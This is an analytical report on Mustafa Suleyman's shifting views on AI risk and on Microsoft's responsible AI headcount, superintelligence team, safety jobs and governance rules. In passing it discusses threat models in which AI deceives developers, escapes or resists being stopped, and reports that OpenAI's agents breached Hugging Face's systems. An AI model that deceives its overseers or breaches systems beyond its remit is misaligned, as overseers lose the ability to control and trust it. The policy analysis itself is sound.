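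In the same month, he told Herrera that an estimate by Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, was "not really a helpful frame". Hubinger had put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity at more than 10 per cent. Suleyman didn't say the figure was too high, or offer one of his own. He said people were worried about the pace of progress and that the industry did not agree enough on building technology to serve humanity. He probably wasn't denying the danger, since TechRadar's *Microsoft's AI chief fires shots at Anthropic* quotes him warning of a "catastrophic threat to human civilization".

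In late November, Suleyman partly sided with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in a different argument. Amodei had accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control for commercial and political advantage, and *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Suleyman agreed with him about the slogans.

Suleyman told Ina Fried of Axios in an interview on 30 November that companies shouldn't build AI they can't align. According to The News International, he added that they should "stop entirely", because the goal is to improve human wellbeing. How strict this rule is depends on who decides that a system can't be aligned, and when. If developers must first show that they can align a system, the rule would probably rule out building any superintelligence for now, given the uncertainty he had admitted a year before. If they need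 to stop only after trying and failing, they could keep building for years.

### How close he is to people who fear extinction

In 2023, Suleyman thought the main danger from AI was bad people using it. People who treat extinction as the central risk usually argue instead that an AI more capable than humans could pursue aims of its own and resist attempts to stop it, even if its owners mean well. Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that he was not in the "intelligence explosion camp", which expects a model to escape, deceive people and acquire resources. He also said that talk of superintelligence had distracted policymakers from more practical problems.

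In the same interview, though, he put the chance of some kind of existential threat within about a decade at a "nontrivial percentage" and said the field needed ten times as many people working on misalignment. He said recursive self-improvement and an AI's ability to set its own goals and act without oversight should make developers pause. These capabilities are close to what people who fear extinction worry about, and his disagreement with them was partly about timing.

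They also disagreed about whether training a very large model was dangerous in itself. Suleyman thought it would be safe to train a model with 100 times the computing power used for GPT-4, because the model would lack autonomy, and he believed that larger models were easier to align. Someone more worried about extinction would reply that dangerous abilities can emerge without anyone designing them, and that a model's good behaviour may not reveal its aims. Suleyman's confidence has since become harder to defend. By September 2026, he was himself pointing to models that could breach computer systems, as OpenAI's agents had breached those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

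Suleyman has since moved closer to this group on when developers should stop, but not on whether they should be building superintelligence now. Many people who expect extinction think it is safest for nobody to build it until researchers know how to control it. Suleyman thinks a careful company should build towards it and stop if it becomes uncontrollable. The company would have to recognise the danger in time and then give up a valuable product. He has supported outside checks on companies' judgement, but told Herrera that placing independent evaluators inside laboratories still faced obstacles, such as finding a neutral third party and agreeing what the evaluators would do.

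### Consistency and convenience

The main argument that Suleyman has been consistent is that what he fears and when he would stop have changed little. He promised to build AGI safely in 2010, and in 2023 he said he would step back from AI self-improvement and autonomy when that became necessary. His pledges of 2025 and 2026 apply the same idea to superintelligence. He has also long believed that people who care about safety should build AI themselves, which fits with joining a larger company and leading a frontier team. He also had good reason to change his timeline. By June 2026, he thought superintelligence was near, according to Decoder's *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*, so he could reasonably talk more about losing control than when he thought it was a decade away.

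The case that Suleyman's views changed with his job rests on what he was willing to build and how fast. At Inflection, which sold a chatbot companion, he said he wasn't trying to build superintelligence. At Microsoft, once the contract with OpenAI allowed it, he announced a team to build it. In 2023 he wanted governments to license powerful AI even if this slowed innovation. When an official who wanted less regulation said in 2025 that America should accelerate, he agreed. His forecasts about work also softened. *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks* (Okemwa, 2026) reported that he had reversed an earlier claim about white-collar jobs and now expected AI to automate dull tasks over the next 18 months without replacing the workers. The new forecast is more comfortable for a company that sells AI to employers, though it may also be more accurate.

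Suleyman's views also suited his employer before he joined Microsoft. In 2023, he argued against releasing future frontier models for anyone to download. He admitted that this was "a total conflict of interest", since free models competed with his company's, but said he still believed he was right.

Suleyman's fears about AI have changed less than his proposed remedies. He has worried about misuse and loss of control throughout, but he has come to put more weight on voluntary commitments by companies and less on government regulation. New evidence about AI can explain why he became more worried about control, but it explains much less well why he became keener on speed. His job is probably the reason for that change.

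## How many people at Microsoft work on responsible AI?

Microsoft has published two counts of its responsible AI staff: nearly 350 people in May 2023 and over 400 at the end of that year. Suleyman joined in March 2024, so he can't have caused that growth. He has said a great deal about safety, but neither his statements nor Microsoft's 2025 and 2026 transparency reports give a headcount, so there is no public figure for the period since he arrived.

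### The two counts

Natasha Crampton gave the first count on 1 May 2023, in a post that also defended the closure of the Ethics and Society team. She counted nearly 350 people, 129 of whom worked on responsible AI full time. For the others, she wrote, it was "a core part of their jobs". She said the number had grown since 2017 but gave no earlier figure, so it is impossible to tell whether breaking up the team had reduced it. She also said that Microsoft's leaders had committed to hiring more people, assigning more staff to responsible AI full time and training others across the company.

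A year later, Microsoft reported that the group had grown by 16.6 per cent in the second half of 2023, from 350 people to over 400, and that more than half of them worked on responsible AI full time. Growth of 16.6 per cent from exactly 350 gives about 408 people, but Crampton had written "nearly" 350, so both figures may be slightly lower.

The number of full-time staff grew much faster than the total. It was 129 in May 2023, and by May 2024 Microsoft reported that more than half of the total worked full time. That means at least 201 people if the total was 401, a rise of about 56 per cent or more, and at least 205 if it was 408, a rise of about 59 per cent or more. A few people could have switched to full-time work between Suleyman's arrival in March 2024 and the publication of the full-time figure that May, but Microsoft dates the growth in the total to 2023.

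The part-time group shrank over the same period, from about 221 members in May 2023 (350 minus 129) to at most 203 (408 minus 205). The whole net increase was therefore in full-time staff, and at least 18 part-time members must have switched to full-time work or left the count. Many probably switched, because Crampton had announced that Microsoft would do this. A switch raises the hours that go into the work without raising the headcount. If each part-time member counts as half a person, Microsoft's responsible AI staff grew by more than a quarter, well above the published 16.6 per cent.

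The seven people laid off from the Ethics and Society team in March 2023 were equal to about 5 per cent of the full-time responsible AI staff that Microsoft counted two months later. The company went on to add at least ten full-time people for each one it had laid off, but they didn't necessarily do the same work. Microsoft said its full-time numbers had grown in central infrastructure for responsible AI, red teaming, and assessing whether products were ready to launch, but it didn't list the design work that the Ethics and Society team had done.

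### Who Microsoft counts

The count includes people in policy, engineering, research, sales and other functions. Some are experts in a subject, while others set up procedures and check that colleagues follow them. Microsoft doesn't say how many do each kind of work, or how many hours a week someone must spend on responsible AI for it to be "a core part" of their job.

The largest group that Microsoft describes separately is the champions in its divisions. There were over 140 by the 2024 report, including more than 50 who joined during 2023. If Microsoft counts them all, they make up about a third of the total. Most are probably part-time, since senior leaders choose them from the staff of their own organisations. The total would therefore count a champion who advises colleagues between other tasks the same as someone who attacks AI models full-time.

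The people Microsoft added to its responsible AI team in 2023 included both new hires and existing employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024). Moving existing staff can be a real change in priorities. An engineer who leaves a product team to test models for dangerous behaviour adds as much to safety as an equally skilled new hire, and the product team loses an engineer. But the count also rises by one if an engineer gets a responsible AI title and keeps doing much the same work.

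For the same reason, the count could have left out most of the damage to the Ethics and Society team. Most of the people who left the team in the October 2022 reorganisation stayed at Microsoft. Microsoft could still count them as long as responsible AI was a core part of their new jobs, even if they spent half as much time on it as before.

In *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024), the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, argued that "responsible AI" covers so many activities that the headcount reveals little about safety. It described the part-time members' duties as "part-time or occasional", which is less than the "core part" Crampton had claimed. Neither description includes figures for hours.

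The Center wrongly attributed one of its examples to Microsoft's responsible AI team. It quoted a line about speeding up discovery in the natural sciences, but in Microsoft's report that line describes a programme that gives academics outside the company access to AI models. The programme had 212 lead researchers at 117 institutions, and their projects aren't evidence of what Microsoft's own 400 people do.

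Its other examples are better. Microsoft's researchers had built a prototype add-in for Excel that helps people check AI-generated code, and had studied when programmers find code suggestions most helpful. The Center thought this sounded more like market research than safety research. Microsoft presented the work as a way to stop people relying too much on AI output. That is a fair defence of the add-in, because someone who trusts faulty code may put it into use. It is weaker for the study of helpful suggestions, which would be worth doing for commercial reasons alone.

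The Center went further and claimed that a large portion of the team did basic quality control, but a few research projects can't show this. Microsoft's report credits the projects to researchers affiliated with the company's research division and the Aether committee, and doesn't make clear how many of those researchers are in the count.

The Center's criticism was better supported on catastrophic risk. It searched Microsoft's 40-page report for words such as "catastrophe", "weapon", "virus" and "nuclear" and found none. The search was a little unfair, because Microsoft did write that outside experts would test highly capable models for abilities related to biosecurity and cybersecurity. But Microsoft was still building up that outside testing, and it didn't say how many of its own staff worked on such risks. Readers couldn't tell from the published total whether fifty people worked on catastrophic-risk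 safety or almost none.

Of the areas that grew, red teaming is the most likely to include work on catastrophic risks. But more staff doesn't necessarily mean more of that work. Microsoft had recently widened its red teaming from security to other harms, such as AI systems that produce stereotypes, and some of the new people may have worked on those.

A staff count also doesn't include outsiders who do safety work for Microsoft. In its 2026 report, Microsoft wrote that over the previous year it had worked with ten firms that had general expertise in AI risk and red teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialised in severe risks, including biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Before Microsoft released Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, over 250 licensed clinicians from more than two dozen countries helped evaluate it, along with members of the public.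 Most of these clinicians were probably not Microsoft employees. A company can use outside specialists to test for severe risks while employing very few itself, so a low headcount would not prove that it neglects safety.

### The share of AI staff

The Center for AI Policy estimated that "at most" about 4 per cent of Microsoft's AI workforce was working on responsibility. It assumed that Microsoft had the equivalent of 300 people working full time on responsible AI, and divided that by the 7,133 AI employees that glass.ai, a data company, had counted at Microsoft in March 2023, which gives 4.2 per cent.

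The 300 is a reasonable guess. Counting 201 people as full time and each of the other 199 as half gives about 300. If the part-time members spent one day a week on responsible AI, the full-time equivalent would be about 240 people and the share 3.4 per cent. If they spent four days a week, it would be about 360 people and 5 per cent.

A bigger problem is that the Center divided the number of responsible AI staff at the end of 2023 by the size of the AI workforce in March of that year, before most of the growth in responsible AI staff. It wrote "at most" because, as it acknowledged, the AI workforce had presumably grown since then. The table gives the result for several ways of counting, first with the March 2023 workforce and then with one 50% larger. The larger figure is only an illustration, because the size of the workforce at the end of 2023 is unknown.

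| Responsible AI staff | Number | Share of 7,133 AI employees | Share of 10,700 AI employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full time, May 2023 | 129 | 1.8% | – |
| Everyone counted, May 2023 | 350 | 4.9% | – |
| Full time, end of 2023 (minimum) | 201 | 2.8% | 1.9% |
| Full-time equivalents assumed by the Center for AI Policy | 300 | 4.2% | 2.8% |
| Everyone counted, end of 2023 | 400 | 5.6% | 3.7% |

The figures for May 2023 are the most reliable in the table, because glass.ai's count is only two months older. The share was 1.8 per cent counting only full-time staff and 4.9 per cent counting everyone. Counting part-time members as half, as the Center in effect did, gives 3.4 per cent. All the later shares depend on how fast Microsoft's AI workforce grew during 2023.

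"At most" is also too strong. A larger workforce would bring the share below 4 per cent, but giving the part-time members more weight would raise it. If all 400 people are counted as full-time, the AI workforce would have had to reach 10,000 by the end of 2023 for the share to fall to 4 per cent.

The full-time share probably rose during 2023, because the AI workforce would have had to grow by more than about 56 per cent, to roughly 11,100 people, for it to fall, and that would have been very fast. The share for everyone counted rose only if the workforce grew by less than about 17 per cent, to roughly 8,300. Microsoft could easily have exceeded that, especially since Nadella was pushing every product team to adopt generative AI, which may have turned many ordinary software engineers into AI employees.

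Microsoft's responsible AI staff also include salespeople and policy specialists, whom glass.ai may not have classed as AI employees, so part of the 4 per cent may come from people outside the 7,133. The Center's estimate still shows that responsible AI staff were a small minority on any reasonable assumption, since every version in the table puts them at between roughly one in fifty and one in eighteen of the people working on AI. But the range is far too wide to detect a change of one or two percentage points, which is about what a new executive might achieve in a couple of years.

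### Since 2023

In its 2025 report, Microsoft described its responsible AI community, including the more specialised roles it had created in each division, but didn't say how many people belonged to it. The 2026 report has no total either, and neither report gives a staffing budget. In the foreword to the 2026 report, Crampton wrote that Microsoft invests in responsible AI "with the same seriousness we bring to advancing AI systems", which a reader could check only with figures for both.

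Some numbers in the 2026 report could be mistaken for a count of responsible AI staff. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped rewrite the Responsible AI Standard, but they included security and product staff, and Microsoft doesn't say how many of them worked on responsible AI permanently. More than 3,000 engineers attended workshops on the risks of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The workshops trained many people who build products but didn't add to the responsible AI staff. The report uses the figure "approximately 400 people" only for workers at a data centre in Washington State.

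Microsoft may have dropped the headcount because it no longer looked impressive. In 2024 the company listed the 16.6 per cent increase among its key achievements, alongside the 99 per cent of employees who had completed a training module on responsible AI. The later reports still include a 99 per cent completion rate for training but no headcount. Companies tend to publish figures that make them look good, so the omission is weak evidence that growth slowed or reversed. There are also more innocent possible explanations, such as less public interest, since Crampton gave the first count while answering criticism of the layoffs and by 2025 fewer people were asking. Microsoft had also spread responsible AI duties more widely, which makes it harder to decide whom to count.

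Microsoft has since cut jobs. In July 2025 it announced cuts to 4 per cent of its workforce, its largest layoff since 2023, while it was spending billions on AI infrastructure, according to Procurement Magazine (2025). The magazine gave no breakdown by team, so the responsible AI staff could have lost nobody, or many more than the 16 people out of 400 that an even cut would have removed. Layoffs at Microsoft have fallen unevenly before. In March 2023, company-wide cuts eliminated every remaining job in the Ethics and Society team.

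Microsoft's experts received more than 1,300 generative AI cases in 2024 and nearly 2,500 in the year to June 2026. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that Microsoft had more experts, because it had also made each case quicker to process. By 2026, product teams answered a few factual questions and an automatic system directed them to the requirements that applied to their product.

AI has taken over some of the testing too. In the method Microsoft described in 2025, one AI model plays a hostile user and tries to get harmful answers out of the system under test. Another model then labels the harmful answers, following instructions written by human experts, and people check a share of its labels against their own. With tools like these, a team of the same size can run many more tests than it could in 2023, so even if Microsoft published a later headcount, it would be hard to compare with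 the earlier ones.

A higher total wouldn't be enough to credit Suleyman, because the staff was already growing. If it had continued to grow by 16.6 per cent every six months, there would be about 1,000 people by the end of 2026, though few teams keep up such a pace for three years. Most of these people also work outside his control, in the Office of Responsible AI, the research division and other product groups. He can most directly add or remove staff in Microsoft AI, but neither published count separates staff by division.

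## What has the superintelligence team put into safety?

The MAI Superintelligence Team is the part of Microsoft AI that Suleyman runs most directly. He launched it in November 2025, nine days after Microsoft announced the new OpenAI contract that made it possible. Microsoft has advertised several safety jobs on the team, mostly for engineers who would make Copilot behave well. Microsoft AI also has a group that studies the risks of frontier models. But Microsoft doesn't appear to have said how many people do this work or how much computing power they get, so outsiders can't calculate how much the team puts into safety.

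### The contract with OpenAI

Under its old agreement with OpenAI, Microsoft could not pursue AGI by itself until 2030, according to The Decoder. Suleyman told Goldman and Kahn that the agreement's cap on the size of Microsoft's models was "a big limitation" for a company of its scale.

The cap still allowed fairly large models. In August 2025, under the old terms, Microsoft AI announced MAI-1-preview, a language model it had trained on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to systems-analysis.ru's *MAI (Microsoft)*. For comparison, Suleyman's start-up Inflection had expected to have 22,000 of the same chips by the end of 2023.

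Microsoft decided to build frontier models while its contract with OpenAI still barred it from doing so. Suleyman told Decoder that the company made the decision in early 2025 and brought it to the negotiations with OpenAI. The new agreement, which Microsoft (2025) announced on 28 October, lets the company pursue AGI alone or with other partners. The one remaining cap limits the computing power of models that use OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI declares that AGI has arrived. It is well above the computing power behind the leading models of 2025.

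An independent panel must now verify any declaration by OpenAI that it has reached AGI. The software developer Simon Willison writes that an earlier agreement defined AGI as systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits for OpenAI's earliest investors.

The old contract explains why Microsoft had no superintelligence team, but it would be a poor explanation for any lack of alignment research. The new agreement let Microsoft keep its rights to the code for fine-tuning OpenAI's models and to their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Researchers can use these to study how a model works inside and test how further training changes its behaviour. Microsoft could probably have done a good deal of safety research on frontier models without training one.

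### The launch

Suleyman announced the team on 6 November 2025, with himself as leader and Karén Simonyan as chief scientist. Microsoft had hired several of its researchers away from Google, DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Suleyman would not tell Goldman and Kahn how many chips the team had, but he wrote that a cluster of GB200s, Nvidia chips newer than the H100, was already running.

Suleyman did not name a head of safety in his announcements or in the interviews he gave that day. The launch page, *MAI’s Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision* (Suleyman, 2025), listed five hiring areas: pre-training, post-training, multimodal, infrastructure and products. Safety was not a separate area, although some safety work is part of post-training, in which developers adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned from a huge amount of text.

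Suleyman told Axios that it would be "a good year or two" before the team produced frontier models. He still ran Copilot, Bing and Edge, so at first he had to divide his time between consumer products and superintelligence.

Suleyman was willing to give up some capability to keep people in control, according to *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025). One concern was that people need to control models in language they understand, while today's models turn words and images into long lists of numbers. A model that reasoned entirely in such lists might be more capable, but its developers would find it harder to check. This commitment is more specific than most of what he said at the launch, and outsiders could eventually test it by looking at how the team's models reason.

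### *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*

Suleyman explained the reasons for the team in an essay published the same day. He thinks a system that could keep learning and improving until it far exceeded people at everything would be more valuable than anything humanity has known. But he writes that nobody he has met, including safety researchers, has a reassuring answer to how people would contain or align it. People would have to do so constantly because the system would keep changing. Every laboratory, start-up and government would also have to succeed, since one uncontrolled system could cause a disaster.

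Suleyman's solution is to build a different kind of superintelligence, made up of specialised systems that each target particular problems and have limits on how independently they can act. He thinks these systems would pose "less severe alignment or containment challenges". He wants developers to put avoiding harm ahead of accelerating, and he rejects the idea of a race to AGI.

Suleyman's main example is medical diagnosis. Microsoft AI's system MAI-DxO solved 85 per cent of the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Case Challenges, difficult cases in which readers must diagnose a patient. He writes that human doctors reach about 20 per cent at most and order many more expensive tests. A system like this could save lives without being able to run a company or write a computer virus.

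The argument is plausible for medicine, because a system with fewer abilities and less access to the world has fewer ways to cause harm. It is weaker for another of his examples, an AI companion that would help everyone learn, get things done and cope with daily life. Such a companion would need broad knowledge, access to people's accounts and some freedom to act, all of which he proposes to limit.

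Suleyman also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits. He asks how sure developers can be that they won't lose control, and who should judge, but he doesn't answer either question. He admits less safe systems might develop faster, and says companies and governments will have to coordinate to prevent this. He doesn't commit Microsoft to any particular test, budget or number of safety researchers.

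### Whether the team's models fit the essay

The team's first flagship reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, was general-purpose. Microsoft AI (2026) introduced it as competitive with models of similar size on scientific reasoning and coding. Suleyman told Decoder that the model was "fairly neutral" and that customers could improve it for their own uses. He described the larger project as a "hill-climbing machine" that could steadily improve at any objective Microsoft chose. He said Microsoft needed to train "frontier models of all scales" (Çelebi, 2025, *Microsoft gains AGI independence under new deal with OpenAI*).

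He had also changed his description of superintelligence. In the essay, he proposed a set of specialised systems, but in the Decoder interview seven months later, he called a superintelligence a "general-purpose learner" that could immediately understand a subject it had never encountered.

A general model could still be the starting point for specialised ones. Microsoft AI has partnered with the Mayo Clinic, an American non-profit hospital group, to train a new healthcare model. MAI-DxO, the essay's best example of a specialised system, is an orchestrator (a program that coordinates other AI models), so it probably relied on general models.

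Specialising a product makes people safer only if the general model underneath is safe too. If that model could help someone design a weapon, building a medical product on it wouldn't remove that ability from the original, which Microsoft also offers to other developers. The team would need to limit the general model's dangerous abilities or control who could use them.

Suleyman's plans for self-improvement are harder to reconcile with the essay. He told Axios that performance gains would come from recursive self-improvement (RSI), and that "we are also pursuing RSI, and we should". In the essay, continuous self-improvement is one of the main reasons containment is so hard. He may have meant something modest, such as AI that helps engineers design its successor while they approve each step. Even so, he was pursuing an ability he had named two years earlier as a reason for developers to pause.

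Suleyman's rejection of a race is easier to defend, because the team avoided one shortcut. It trained MAI-Thinking-1 without distillation, in which developers train a model on a better model's answers. Suleyman said that building a great laboratory would take another two or three years, and that Microsoft could buy models from OpenAI and Anthropic in the meantime. He said that MAI-Thinking-1 roughly matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on coding benchmarks, but that OpenAI still made the best models in the world.

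However, his main reason for avoiding distillation was competitive. He thought that a model trained on another model's answers might never surpass it, and he wanted Microsoft to "set the frontier". On its website, Microsoft AI promises to "move fast" and build the world's most powerful models. Avoiding distillation is a patient way to compete, but other laboratories will still see a large company trying to overtake them.

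The essay's case for safety depends heavily on keeping systems narrow. Suleyman hoped that humanist superintelligence would serve people "regardless of the status of frontier safety and alignment research". If the team builds general models instead, it can't rely on narrowness for safety and will need more of that research.

### Objections from both sides

Some critics think Suleyman is too cautious. Albergotti quotes a manifesto in which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argues that any slowdown in AI will cause deaths that AI could have prevented. Suleyman agrees about the benefits, and told Axios that he and his colleagues were "accelerationists", but he argues that specialised systems can provide new treatments without the danger of losing control. The manifesto's argument is also incomplete, because it leaves out the people whom unsafe AI might kill.

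In October 2025, hundreds of prominent people, including Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, called for a ban on building superintelligence. Suleyman can reply that he is building a limited kind, but he has accepted much of their argument by admitting that nobody knows how to contain or align the unlimited kind. His reply would be stronger if Microsoft published the limits and let outsiders check them.

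Axios also raised a commercial objection, that extra safeguards could make Microsoft's models more expensive or less efficient than its rivals'. Suleyman admitted this was difficult to manage. Albergotti is more optimistic about the business case. He thinks Suleyman is genuinely concerned about safety, and that Microsoft's customers also want control because they can't leave important tasks to unpredictable software.

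Albergotti's point is a good reason for Microsoft to spend money on reliability, but reliability is only part of safety. A company that buys office software wants it to process invoices correctly and will notice when it doesn't. Such a customer has much less reason to pay for research into whether a more capable model would deceive its developers.

Goldman and Kahn were sceptical of the word "superintelligence", which they said was, for now, better marketing than science. Microsoft was following Meta, which had renamed its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs a few months earlier. The fashionable name is a reason to check whether the safety work has staff and computing power, though it doesn't show that the work is insincere.

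A different worry is that if AI systems could suffer, it might be wrong to build very intelligent ones that must always serve people and can have no aims of their own. Suleyman responds that "AIs are not conscious", as Constantin quotes him. He told Decoder that suffering is inherently biological and that models have nothing like a pain network. This is a respectable view, but philosophers disagree about whether consciousness requires biology. If he is wrong, his principle that humans matter more than AI gives little guidance on how to treat a system that can suffer.

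### Safety staff

A job advertisement, *Member of Futures Team (Frontier Risk & Alignment)*, is the clearest evidence that Microsoft AI works on catastrophic risk. Microsoft sought a researcher in London for a group that studies frontier risks and alignment, including preparing for superintelligence and the safety of AI agents that interact with one another. The researcher would help define how the models should behave and advise on safety tests, the Frontier Governance Framework and whether models are ready for release.

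In 2024, the Center for AI Policy asked Microsoft to say more about who was working on extreme risks and what they were doing. The advertisement partly answers the second question. It shows that Microsoft AI has a dedicated group and wants the group's research to influence releases, though the researcher it hires would only advise on them. Microsoft did not name the group's leader or give its size.

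Most of the other safety jobs are for engineers. Microsoft advertised for people to work on safety post-training in Redmond in December 2025 (*Member of Technical Staff, AI Safety Post-Training*, 2025) and in New York the following March (*Member of Technical Staff, AI Safety Post-Training*, 2026). It also sought a machine-learning engineer in London to develop safety measures and train programs that classify content (*Member of Technical Staff*). A fourth job, in Mountain View, California, covered models that handle images, video and sound as well as text (Microsoft AI, *Member of Technical Staff*).

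These engineers test a model for harmful behaviour, collect examples of better answers, and train it further on them. They also build automated attacks to find new failures. These methods can reduce catastrophic risks, for example by training a model to refuse to help make a biological weapon. But Microsoft described the work mainly in terms of the millions of people who use Copilot, so much of it is probably responsible AI work on everyday harms.

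The advertisements are poor evidence of how many safety staff the team has. Microsoft may have left some of the jobs unfilled or hired some people to replace others who left. *Member of Technical Staff, AI Safety Post-Training* advertises almost the same post-training job without mentioning the superintelligence team, so some of these engineers may work for Microsoft AI more widely. If Microsoft filled any of the jobs with its own employees, the team gained safety staff without the company hiring anyone for those jobs.

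A few safety specialists could still be a large share of the team, which Suleyman called "small but exceptional" at its launch. If the team had 200 members, 20 safety engineers would make up 10 per cent of it, more than twice the Center for AI Policy's estimate for Microsoft as a whole. Without the actual sizes of the team and its safety staff, this is only an illustration.

### Published research

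The most substantial safety publication from Suleyman's division is probably the technical report on MAI-Thinking-1. Microsoft AI wrote in the *MAI Thinking 1 Model Card* that the report covers the model's safety and alignment evaluations in extensive detail. Evaluations show how a finished model behaves, which is different from researching new ways to align models or trying to explain what happens inside them, known as interpretability.

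Such research from the superintelligence team is hard to find. Some may exist under individual researchers' names, and the frontier-risk group was recruiting someone to write papers. Suleyman has published a paper and an article in *Nature* about the danger of AI that seems conscious, but neither provides a technical method for controlling such AI.

Microsoft is also partnering with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. According to UK AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*, the two will develop better ways to test for dangerous capabilities and check whether safeguards work. This work is directly relevant to frontier models, but the partnership is with Microsoft as a company, so it isn't evidence of what Suleyman's team contributes.

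### Computing power

More details about the team's chips emerged between the launch and mid-2026. The team trained the base model for MAI-Thinking-1 on 8,192 GB200 chips at one site, according to Lockwood. The model learned first from 30 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), then from another 3.4 trillion with more science, mathematics and code, and finally from 150 billion in a stage that used half as many chips. These stages mostly build a model's general abilities, and developers usually do most of their safety training afterwards.

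The team has access to more chips than it used for that model, but it isn't clear how many. Microsoft advertised for an engineer to maintain "multi-gigawatt clusters" with tens of thousands of chips (*Member of Technical Staff, Hardware Health*). But a GB200 chip needs roughly two kilowatts, including its share of the other equipment, so even 100,000 of them would use only about a fifth of a gigawatt. Microsoft may have been describing the power it plans to have.

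Microsoft doesn't appear to have published the share of this computing power that goes to safety. The share could easily fall as the team grows. A fixed allocation of 400 chips, for example, would be about 5 per cent of a cluster of 8,192 but 1 per cent of a cluster of 40,000.

If Microsoft published a figure, it would also need to define what counts as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions, or to admit when it doesn't know something, makes it both safer and more useful. If Microsoft counted all such training as safety, the share could look large even if very little went to research on loss of control. The most informative figure would separate that research from ordinary product training.

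### Suleyman's new job in 2026

In March 2026, Nadella took Copilot away from Suleyman so he could concentrate on building models. Jacob Andreou, a former Snap executive who had worked under Suleyman, took charge of the Copilot experience for consumers and businesses. He now reports to Nadella. Three other executives lead the Microsoft 365 apps and the Copilot platform. Nadella and Suleyman explained the change in messages to employees, which Microsoft published in *Announcing Copilot leadership update*.

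The change also helped Microsoft simplify its products. According to Fortune (2026), it had at one point offered more than a dozen versions of Copilot, which confused customers. Suleyman kept his title as chief executive of Microsoft AI and a seat on the new Copilot leadership team, and Andreou still reports to him informally. By September, Herrera was describing Suleyman as the executive who leads AI model development at Microsoft.

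Suleyman wrote to employees that he had come to Microsoft "with an overriding mission: to create Superintelligence". That may have been his own ambition, but it wasn't the job Nadella gave him in 2024, when Microsoft's contract with OpenAI ruled it out. Decoder asked him whether this had been the plan when Microsoft hired him, and he said only that it had been the plan for the last 18 months, or since about the end of 2024.

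Nadella connected Suleyman's new job with safety more directly than he had in 2024. He wrote that Suleyman was uniquely qualified to advance the models while keeping "human control, agency, and economic opportunity" at the centre. But he was more specific about commercial goals, such as lower costs and models that met businesses' needs. He promised the talent and computing power to build the models but did not reserve any of it for safety. Suleyman wrote that the team's long-term computing plan was "locked".

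Microsoft soon hired Ali Farhadi, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, as a corporate vice president under Suleyman, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft’s latest AI hire frees Mustafa Suleyman to chase superintelligence*. The article links the appointment to Microsoft's push to build its own models and doesn't mention any responsibility for safety.

The reorganisation gave Suleyman more time to decide how Microsoft trains its models, including how much safety work to do before they reach a product. It also took Copilot away from him, though most of the safety engineering jobs his team had advertised were for protecting that product. Microsoft had posted the New York job less than two weeks earlier. Neither message to employees specified whether the Copilot safety engineers would stay with the superintelligence team or move to Andreou's organisation.

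## Which safety rules and tests changed, and who changed them?

Microsoft's company-wide safety rules changed a good deal between 2024 and 2026, mostly because of the Office of Responsible AI, promises made alongside governments, and new laws. Suleyman's main contribution is a draft code of conduct for his division's models. Microsoft AI published the draft in September 2026 and intends to apply the code from 2027.

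### The Frontier Governance Framework

The framework grew out of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024. In its 2025 report, Microsoft also described the framework as one of several new policies on developing and releasing models, which it introduced partly to prepare for the European Union's AI Act. Suleyman had been at Microsoft for only two months when the company made the commitments, and Microsoft doesn't mention him in its account of the framework's origin.

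Under the framework, Microsoft's evaluators rate the risk from each dangerous capability, and the company promises to pause if it can't reduce a serious risk enough. But Microsoft judges its own models, so the strictness of the limits depends on its evaluators and executives. If the evaluators fail to bring out a model's ability, they will rate the risk too low, and Microsoft will release the model with too few safeguards.

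Microsoft updated the framework in early 2026. It wrote in its 2026 report that it had done this "to address loss of control risks" as agents became more capable. Elsewhere in the report, it wrote that the update clarified how it tracks such risks and that the changes "do not reflect shifts in operational policy". Both statements could be true if its evaluators were already looking for signs of loss of control. The framework's first version covered advanced autonomy, which overlaps with loss of control because a model that acts on its own for long periods is harder to control.

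If Microsoft's procedures stayed the same, the update didn't require more staff or more tests, so the new category is poor evidence of extra safety work. The update did make the company easier to hold to account, because Microsoft now discloses more about its red teaming, risk modeling, and use of outside evaluators. Microsoft said it made the update because of new regulatory requirements and feedback from people inside and outside the company.

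### The rewritten Responsible AI Standard

The framework covers a few extreme capabilities, while the Responsible AI Standard covers Microsoft's AI products generally. Microsoft wrote the first version of the Standard in 2019, revised it in 2022 and added requirements for generative AI in 2023. In 2024 and 2025, it issued guidance on new features, such as agents that can operate a computer. It rewrote the whole Standard for 2026.

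A product team now first classifies its product as a model, a platform service that others can build on, or an application. Each category has core requirements that always apply. The team then checks whether the product also involves a special scenario, such as frontier models, agents or sensitive conversations. A tool that summarises documents might have to meet only the core requirements, while one that also sends emails would also have to meet the requirements for agents. The requirements for frontier models match the Frontier Governance Framework, so teams that follow the Standard should comply with the framework too.

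Microsoft also separated the duties of developers from those of deployers, who put an AI system to use. The new chapter for deployers covers Microsoft's use of other companies' AI applications. The chapter could matter more as Microsoft buys more AI from outside.

The new structure isn't necessarily stricter. Microsoft says its automatic system for assigning requirements helps "right-size" them, which probably means less work for low-risk products. That could give the company's experts more time for dangerous products, or it could just speed up launches.

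Some of the additions set stricter requirements. Microsoft wrote in *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) that it applies some of its most rigorous measures to systems with the most significant cyber capabilities. Its updated security rules, which align with the Standard, include access controls, logs and reliable ways to shut a system down. A new Sensitive Interactions Policy requires teams to prevent chatbots from acting like people, help users avoid emotional entanglement, and provide stronger safeguards for young people.

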